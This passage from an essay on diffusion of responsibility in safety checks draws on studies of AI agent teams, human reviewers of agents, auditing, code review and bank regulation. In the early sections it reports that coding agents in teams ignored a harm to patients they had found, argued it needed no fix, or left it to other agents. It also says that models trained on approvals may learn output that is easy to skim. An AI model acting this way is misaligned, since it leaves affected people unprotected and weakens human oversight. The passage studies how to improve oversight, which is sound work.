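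In some runs, a single agent did the whole job. In others, a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents, which could not message one another. All nine used the same model, one of five from Anthropic's Claude family, and each arrangement ran about 30 times per model. The table shows the percentage of sepsis cases each other arrangement caught minus the percentage this ordinary team caught.

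| Model | Single agent | Team with a safety lead | Team with a safety lead and a safety document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 79 | 84 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 23 | 29 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 38 | 36 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | −1 | 11 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 16 | 19 |

The ordinary Mythos Preview team must have caught at most 16% of cases on average, since the improvement was 84 points and no program can catch more than 100%.

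The safety lead was one of the eight coding agents. The manager made it responsible for the safety of the finished program and allowed it to change any file. The safety document stated the safety requirements, and the manager wrote it before dividing the work. Using both was the most reliable remedy.

Adding reviewers did not reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues tried giving each coder its own reviewer, having the coders review one another, and having the manager review everything. They also told the reviewers to look specifically for safety problems in the whole system. None of these arrangements closed the gap with the single agent, and telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the system's safety did not close it either. Making one agent responsible worked better than making all eight responsible, as the theory of diffusion of responsibility would predict.

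### Whether the agents relied on one another

To see where teams went wrong, another Claude model read the records of every run. It noted whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, seen that it was missing sepsis cases, and tried to fix it. On average, at least one agent in an ordinary team discovered the harm in only 27% of runs. Mythos Preview teams tested less often than single agents, discovered harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix it once they had discovered it. Some agents in teams ignored the problem, argued that it did not need fixing, or said another agent should deal with it.

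Across the five models, single agents caught about 24 percentage points more of the cases than ordinary teams. When the researchers controlled for testing, discovery and attempted fixes, the gap shrank to about four points. They conclude that diffusion of responsibility was a main cause, but the evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests because they did not assign these behaviours at random. The model that read the records was also given each program's final score, which could have influenced its judgement, although it had to support every finding with a quotation.

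Much of the problem seems to be a missing check. Each coder was assigned one part of the program, and the ordinary team's instructions made none of them responsible for testing the whole. The safety lead filled that gap, as an inspector would have if Boeing had assigned one to the door plug. An agent that saw the harm and left it for another agent to handle is closer to diluted vigilance.

Srinivasan and colleagues did not include the teams with reviewers in this analysis, so we don't know whether those reviewers relied on the coders, misunderstood the whole system or made the same trade-off between money and lives. A higher score does not always mean better checking, since a program that treated everyone would catch every case. The safety document raised the score without making agents test more, apparently because it made them more cautious.

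In a second task, agents built a news recommender that had to balance popularity against misinformation. Single agents again did better than teams, by 3 to 17 points depending on the model, but diffusion of responsibility explained much less of the difference. Testing, discovery and attempted fixes accounted for only 16% of the average gap. A safety lead alone made no reliable difference, while a lead with a document closed about two-thirds of the gap. Assigning a lead therefore seems sensible for a team of agents, but a company would have to test whether it works on its own tasks and, because this study used only Claude, with models from other developers.

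### Keeping human reviewers alert

Mitchell and colleagues are more worried about the people who oversee agents. They argue that approving an agent's work for long periods wears down the attention and skill that oversight requires. If developers then train models on those approvals, the models may learn to produce output that is easy to skim, which would make careful review even harder.

They propose many remedies, but their paper is an argument and reports no new experiments. One remedy is to have reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's, which resembles the independent checks that helped in the hospital simulation. Another is to teach reviewers what kinds of mistakes to expect, which partly worked in Skitka's experiment. Neither experiment involved people who approve the work of AI agents.

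Mitchell and colleagues also suggest moving reviewers between tasks, and Yu and colleagues recommend rotation to stop one person from reviewing too much of the agents' code. Neither paper tests rotation. It might prevent habituation, but a new reviewer knows less about a particular agent's usual mistakes. Yu and colleagues' data could not show whether people's stricter early reviews were more accurate than their later ones.

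Other proposals, such as enforced breaks and shifts, are meant to reduce fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that a second person review actions with serious consequences, which could make each reviewer less vigilant.

Mitchell and colleagues' most useful proposal may be to plant known errors in an agent's output and see whether reviewers catch them. Inspectors in other fields already face tests like this, but the paper reports no trial with people who oversee agents. Mitchell and colleagues would treat missed errors as a sign that a reviewer needs a break, a change of task or more training. A company could also use planted errors to test the other proposals, by comparing how many its reviewers catch with and without rotation or a second person. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers may use the results to judge employees'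 performance.

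## Making each checker answerable

Many psychologists favour judging people individually, the practice that worries Mitchell and colleagues. If people relax because nobody can tell who missed a fault, managers may be able to make them careful again by making each person's work visible, a condition called identifiability.

In 1981, Kipling Williams, Stephen Harkins and Bibb Latané asked people to cheer as loudly as they could, alone and in groups. Some participants believed that the researchers could measure their individual noise only when they were alone, and they cheered less loudly in groups. Others believed that the researchers could always measure it, and they cheered as loudly in groups as alone. The promise of individual feedback had a similar effect on the people who monitored a simulated chemical plant in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*.

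The researchers told another group of participants that nobody could measure their individual noise. These people made little effort even when they cheered alone. If a hospital or bank drops its second check, the remaining checker may therefore be no more careful than before if their mistakes never come to light.

Checking is harder to measure than cheering, and checkers who must answer for their work may improve only the part their manager can see.

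### Justifying a judgement

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the evidence on when accountability reduces people's biases, when it makes no difference and when it makes them worse. Tetlock later told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. In the forms that help, people expect to answer to someone they respect whose views they do not know, and they do not feel pressed to defend something they have already said or done.

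An experiment shows why these conditions matter. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people for their opinions on four political issues, including capital punishment. Some thought their answers were confidential. The rest expected to justify them to another participant, whose views were liberal, conservative or unknown. Half wrote down their thoughts before taking a position, and the other half did so afterwards.

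People who knew the other person's views shifted their own towards them. People who did not know, and had not yet taken a position, considered more sides of the issue and anticipated objections. Those who had already taken a position mostly wrote down reasons they were right. Opinions on capital punishment cannot be checked against a correct answer, so the experiment measured how people thought, not whether they made fewer mistakes.

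All three reactions could easily occur during safety checks. A junior nurse who answers to the colleague who drew up the dose knows which answer that colleague expects. An aircraft inspector who has already agreed to a shortcut has a reason to defend it. But a radiologist who reads a mammogram before anyone else's opinion is available cannot simply agree with a colleague.

Managers can hold people accountable for how they reached a decision (process accountability) or for whether it turned out well (outcome accountability). *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) describes laboratory research that mostly favours process accountability. People who had to explain their methods searched for information more thoroughly, gave better-calibrated probabilities and were less likely to keep investing in a failing plan.

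The advantage may not carry over to workplaces. In most of these experiments, participants did not know which methods their evaluators would approve of, so they had to think about what they could defend. A nurse or an auditor usually has a written procedure and can satisfy a manager by appearing to follow it. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter on intelligence analysts, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) report the concern that process rules can become bureaucratic ritual. Hospitals that collect two signatures for a dose have this kind of process accountability.

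Professionals also have careers to protect. *Do the Right Thing* put advertising agency staff in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to favour what the people they answered to would accept over what was most accurate.

Experiments on whether accountability reduces automation bias have had mixed results. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported in 2000 that students made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. *Automation Bias*, a simulator study of professional pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that imposing accountability made no significant difference, but whether pilots felt accountable did matter. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* found that students and commercial pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it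 more often and made fewer errors.

This is weaker evidence for accountability than it seems, because nobody can randomly assign people to feel accountable. Conscientious pilots may both feel responsible and check more. Professional pilots are also already held strongly accountable, so an experimenter's instruction may add little. Accountability might therefore help more in jobs where nobody currently looks at individual work.

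### Putting the audit partner's name on the work

Auditing offers a test outside the laboratory, because several countries began to require audit firms to name the partner who led each audit. *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) studied the first year after the UK made lead partners sign audit reports. Companies' abnormal accruals fell, fewer companies met an earnings threshold, and auditors issued more qualified reports, in which they express reservations about the accounts. Fees also rose. Comparisons with similar companies in the US and elsewhere in Europe generally supported the view that the signature had improved audits.

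The result did not reappear in the Netherlands. *Audit quality effects of an individual audit engagement partner signature mandate* compared Dutch audits before and after a similar rule, and with audits in the UK, which had not adopted one at the same time. It found no substantial change on several measures of quality.

In 2009, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates auditors of listed companies in the United States, first considered requiring partners to sign audit reports in their own names. It thought that signing would itself make partners feel more accountable. Audit firms objected that their partners already had reputations to protect and that personal liability would raise costs. Under a compromise the PCAOB reached in 2015, partners still sign the firm's name, but the firm names the partner on a separate form, filed within 35 days after the audit report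 appears in a company's official filing. The rule took effect on 31 January 2017.

Researchers disagreed about the rule's effects in its first year. Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, found higher audit quality, higher fees and shorter delays. Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, also found that several quality measures rose when they compared the same companies before and after the rule. But they then compared these companies with others that had already disclosed their partners, and with companies whose auditors had signed just before the rule began. On eight of nine measures, the companies under the new rule had not improved significantly more than the others.

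The second comparison is more convincing, since audits can improve for reasons unrelated to a form. It does not prove that naming is useless, because Cunningham and colleagues could not rule out effects of up to a third of a standard deviation, which would be a worthwhile improvement. Fees rose by about 4% relative to the companies that had already named their partners, but did not rise detectably relative to the other group.

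Naming may take years to have an effect, because investors first have to learn each partner's record. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (2024) describes a study of companies that corrected their past accounts. Over the days after a correction, shares in the same partner's other clients did worse than shares in other companies the correction affected, by an average of 0.86 percentage points. A mistake at one client can therefore hurt a partner's standing with the rest, although a careful auditor can also miss a misstatement. The public record still has gaps. PCAOB's *Audit Focus* (2025) reports that the regulator's staff continued to find many deficiencies in the forms.

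Some partners may have responded by protecting themselves. *U.S. Audit partner identification and auditor reporting* (2022) found that auditors became more likely to issue going-concern warnings, which express doubt that a company will survive, and that more of these warnings were false alarms. A partner who fears missing a bankruptcy has good reason to warn when in doubt, but a needless warning can harm a healthy company.

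### One reviewer instead of a team

Naming someone can also settle who should act first. A code change at Meta needs only one approval, and the programmer can ask a whole team to review it. Each member may then assume that a colleague will. Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2023) tested a remedy in a randomised trial with 12,500 programmers, reported in *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*. In half the cases where a programmer had asked only a team, software picked one of the three most suitable reviewers at random and assigned the change to that person.

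When the system named a reviewer for changes that had only a team assigned, those changes spent 11.6% less time in review, including waiting. Reviewers spent about as long looking at each change as before. A developer worried that the assignments would delay other work, but changes that already had a named reviewer took no longer than usual. Meta adopted the system for every change that had only a team assigned.

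Random assignment and a large sample make Meta's trial the best field evidence for giving a check to one person. But it measured speed, not faults found, and a reviewer can look at a page for two minutes without reading it closely. The trial also shows only that people wait for one another to begin, much as Darley and Latané's bystanders did. Since a single approval was enough, few reviewers would have been relying on a second one. Meta could learn more by counting the faults that later turned up in each group's code.

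### Named managers in British banks

After criticising the three lines of defence, the Parliamentary Commission proposed a remedy that became the Senior Managers Regime, which took effect for British banks in 2016. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in one of those areas, regulators can penalise the manager for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it. The regulators must prove that the manager failed to take those steps, because ministers dropped an earlier plan to make managers prove they had acted reasonably.

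A case at TSB shows how the regime can discourage people from relying on someone else's check. In 2018 the bank moved its customers to a new computer system, and many could not use their accounts. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 in 2023. It found that he had not made sure TSB got enough assurance that the contractor running the system was ready. If AI companies had a similar rule, someone at each company would have had a personal reason to ask whether Irregular's test environments were really offline.

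One fine is little evidence that managers in general became more careful. The PRA evaluated the regime in 2020, and most of the firms that answered its survey said the regime had improved behaviour. But firms may be reluctant to criticise a regime to the regulator that runs it, and since the rules covered all banks at once, there was no similar British bank outside the regime for comparison.

In July 2025 the Treasury said it wanted to halve the regime's burden on firms and proposed changes such as having regulators approve fewer appointments in advance. Senior managers would still answer personally for their part of the business. Approving managers before appointment and holding them responsible afterwards are separate checks, so regulators could do less of the first without much harm to the second.

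### Planted faults

When faults are rare, managers cannot judge checkers fairly by the faults that surface later. Suppose an inspector sees 10,000 items a year, ten of them faulty. A careful inspector who finds 90% of faults will still miss two or more in about one year in four. A careless one who finds 70% will miss at most one in about one year in seven. A manager who praised or disciplined inspectors based on a single year's results would often get it wrong.

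If 100 test faults were added, the careful inspector would find about 90 of them and the careless one about 70, a gap that chance would rarely hide. The inspectors' workload would grow by only 1%.

Airports test baggage screeners with software that inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray picture of a passenger's real bag. Whether the screener flags the bag or misses the threat, the screen then shows that the threat was artificial. Managers get a detection rate for each screener, and screeners get feedback they almost never get from real luggage.

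Planted faults are also meant to counter the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 study by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in 10 did, and 30% when one in 100 did.

These figures suggest that planting a small number of faults will measure how well inspectors perform but won't stop them from missing rare faults. In the example above, 100 planted faults raise the share of faulty items from 0.1% to about 1%, the level at which Wolfe's participants missed 30% of targets. Raising it to 10% would take about 1,100 planted faults, which would add 11% to the inspectors' work. Inspectors who expect more faults also tend to raise more false alarms.

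A test fault must never do harm if the checker misses it. The threat in an airport image exists only on the screen, so missing it is harmless. A hospital that put a wrong dose in a real syringe would need someone beside the bed to stop the injection, and the nurses would then know it was a test. Simulations are safer, but nurses know they are in one. Planted faults work best in images, computer code and other records from which the organisation can reliably remove them afterwards. Airport screeners may also come to recognise the stored images, which would raise their scores without improving their ability to spot an unfamiliar weapon.

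### Blame, concealment and lack of time

Managers who want to hold one person responsible may choose whoever signed last. In the Citibank case that would have been the approver, but all three employees misunderstood the software in the same way, and firing him would not have taught his successor which fields to fill in.

Blaming the last person can also make everyone earlier in the chain less careful. *What's in a Name? Reputation and Monitoring in the Audit Market* (2018) summarizes a theoretical model in which this happens among audit partners. When outsiders know only the firm's name, one partner's bad audit damages the others' reputations, so the partners have a reason to watch one another. When outsiders know who led the audit, the leader has more reason to be careful, but the other partners have less reason to watch.

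Either effect could be larger. Suppose the lead partner finds 80% of misstatements and a colleague's review finds half of the rest, so the firm finds 90%. If naming the lead partner raises that partner's rate to 85% but the colleague then finds only 20% of the rest, the firm finds 88%. The model's remedies include raising audit fees, changing incentives within the firm and having regulators monitor audits.

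An organisation can avoid much of this by holding each person in the chain accountable for their own part. If a second nurse finds a wrong dose, the hospital can record both that the first nurse prepared it wrongly and that the second caught it. The first nurse then answers for the mistake even though a colleague fixed it. Without such records, the nurses are held responsible only for errors that get past both of them, and the second nurse is the easiest to blame for those.

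But people may stop recording errors that count against them. A nurse who spots a friend's mistake might correct it without reporting it. Tetlock and Mellers describe managers at the food company H. J. Heinz who received bonuses only if earnings rose each year. The managers shifted the timing of shipments and prepaid for services to produce steady growth, at a cost to the company. Tetlock and Mellers also warn that analysts scored individually may hoard information or sabotage one another, which would be a serious problem for two people checking each other's work.

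One response is to collect reports of mistakes separately from any system that punishes them. In the United States, pilots can report mistakes confidentially to a programme run by NASA, and the FAA generally waives penalties for inadvertent violations reported within ten days. Planting faults also helps, because the manager knows where they are, so a checker cannot hide a miss. Managers could still manipulate the results, as at Heinz, by choosing easy faults to make their department look good, so someone outside the department should choose them.

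How managers introduce accountability may also matter. Patil and colleagues point out that a word or two can turn a polite request for an explanation into a demand, and that people react badly to controls that imply they are lazy or incompetent. They suspect that process accountability did well in experiments partly because researchers respectfully interviewed participants accountable for their process about their methods, while participants accountable for outcomes often got only a bonus or a score.

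Accountability also does little for people who lack the time to check or the power to act on what they find. The heads of risk at HBOS could have signed a statement of responsibilities and still lost their arguments with the lending divisions. Making ward nurses personally answerable for independent double checks would not give them the extra five minutes needed for each set of medicines.

Meta's experience shows how hard it is to find reviewers who have both time and knowledge. In another randomised trial, with 28,000 programmers, the company's software moved less busy reviewers up its list of recommendations. The top-ranked reviewer's workload fell by 18%, but programmers chose that person for 20% of changes instead of 30%. Programmers looked further down the list when the suggested reviewer did not know the code well enough.

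A fair system would hold people responsible only for checks they have the time, knowledge and authority to make. It should also protect those who object. Tetlock and Mellers suggest that outcome accountability can help, because an organisation that later scores who was right can compensate people who took unpopular positions. Under such a system, OpenAI's testers, who felt that the GPT-4o update was slightly off, would have received credit for their warning once the fault became obvious, even though nobody had acted on it.

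### Changing the checks instead

Managers can also reduce checkers' reliance on each other by hiding the first checker's result, giving the two checkers different tasks or dropping one of the checks. The table uses invented figures and the formula for inspectors whose misses are correlated. Each checker would find 80% of faults alone but has become less vigilant and finds 70%. The correlation between their misses is 0.3 when they do the same check.

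| Arrangement | Faults missed |
|---|---|
| Two relaxed checkers doing the same check | 15% |
| The same check, with both answerable and back to 80% | 9% |
| Different checks that miss different faults, with both still at 70% | 9% |
| Different checks, with both back to 80% | 4% |
| One checker who finds 80% | 20% |
| One checker who finds 90% | 10% |

In this example, giving the two people different checks helps as much as restoring their full attention. It is often easier, because the manager does not need to measure how careful anyone is. The third Citi employee who noticed the odd balances and the mechanic who measures how far an elevator moves both have a chance of catching an error that fooled the person before them. Each also has a task nobody else is doing, which removes one of the usual conditions for loafing. The designated safety lead in Srinivasan and colleagues' AI teams had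 such a task. But if either person skips their check, the other will not make up for it.

Hiding the first result has little downside when the second person can work from the original material, as a radiologist or a code reviewer can. It prevents priming and keeps the second person from simply agreeing with a known opinion, as Tetlock's participants did. The second person can still rely on knowing that a colleague is also checking, though the blinded Berlin inspectors showed no sign of doing so. Hospitals would gain less from hiding the first result when staff are simply comparing a label with an order, a check that Pfeiffer and colleagues think can never be truly independent.

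Dropping a check makes sense when the second person adds little and the organisation uses the time saved to improve the remaining check. In the table, a lone checker must find more than 85% of faults to do better than the two relaxed ones. Scanning a barcode on every dose might achieve that for wrong-drug errors, as long as the printers work and nurses do not override the scanner. A hospital that simply removed the second nurse would be relying on the other to become more careful. Some nurses probably would, but the people who cheered alone in 1981 tried harder only if they thought someone could measure them.
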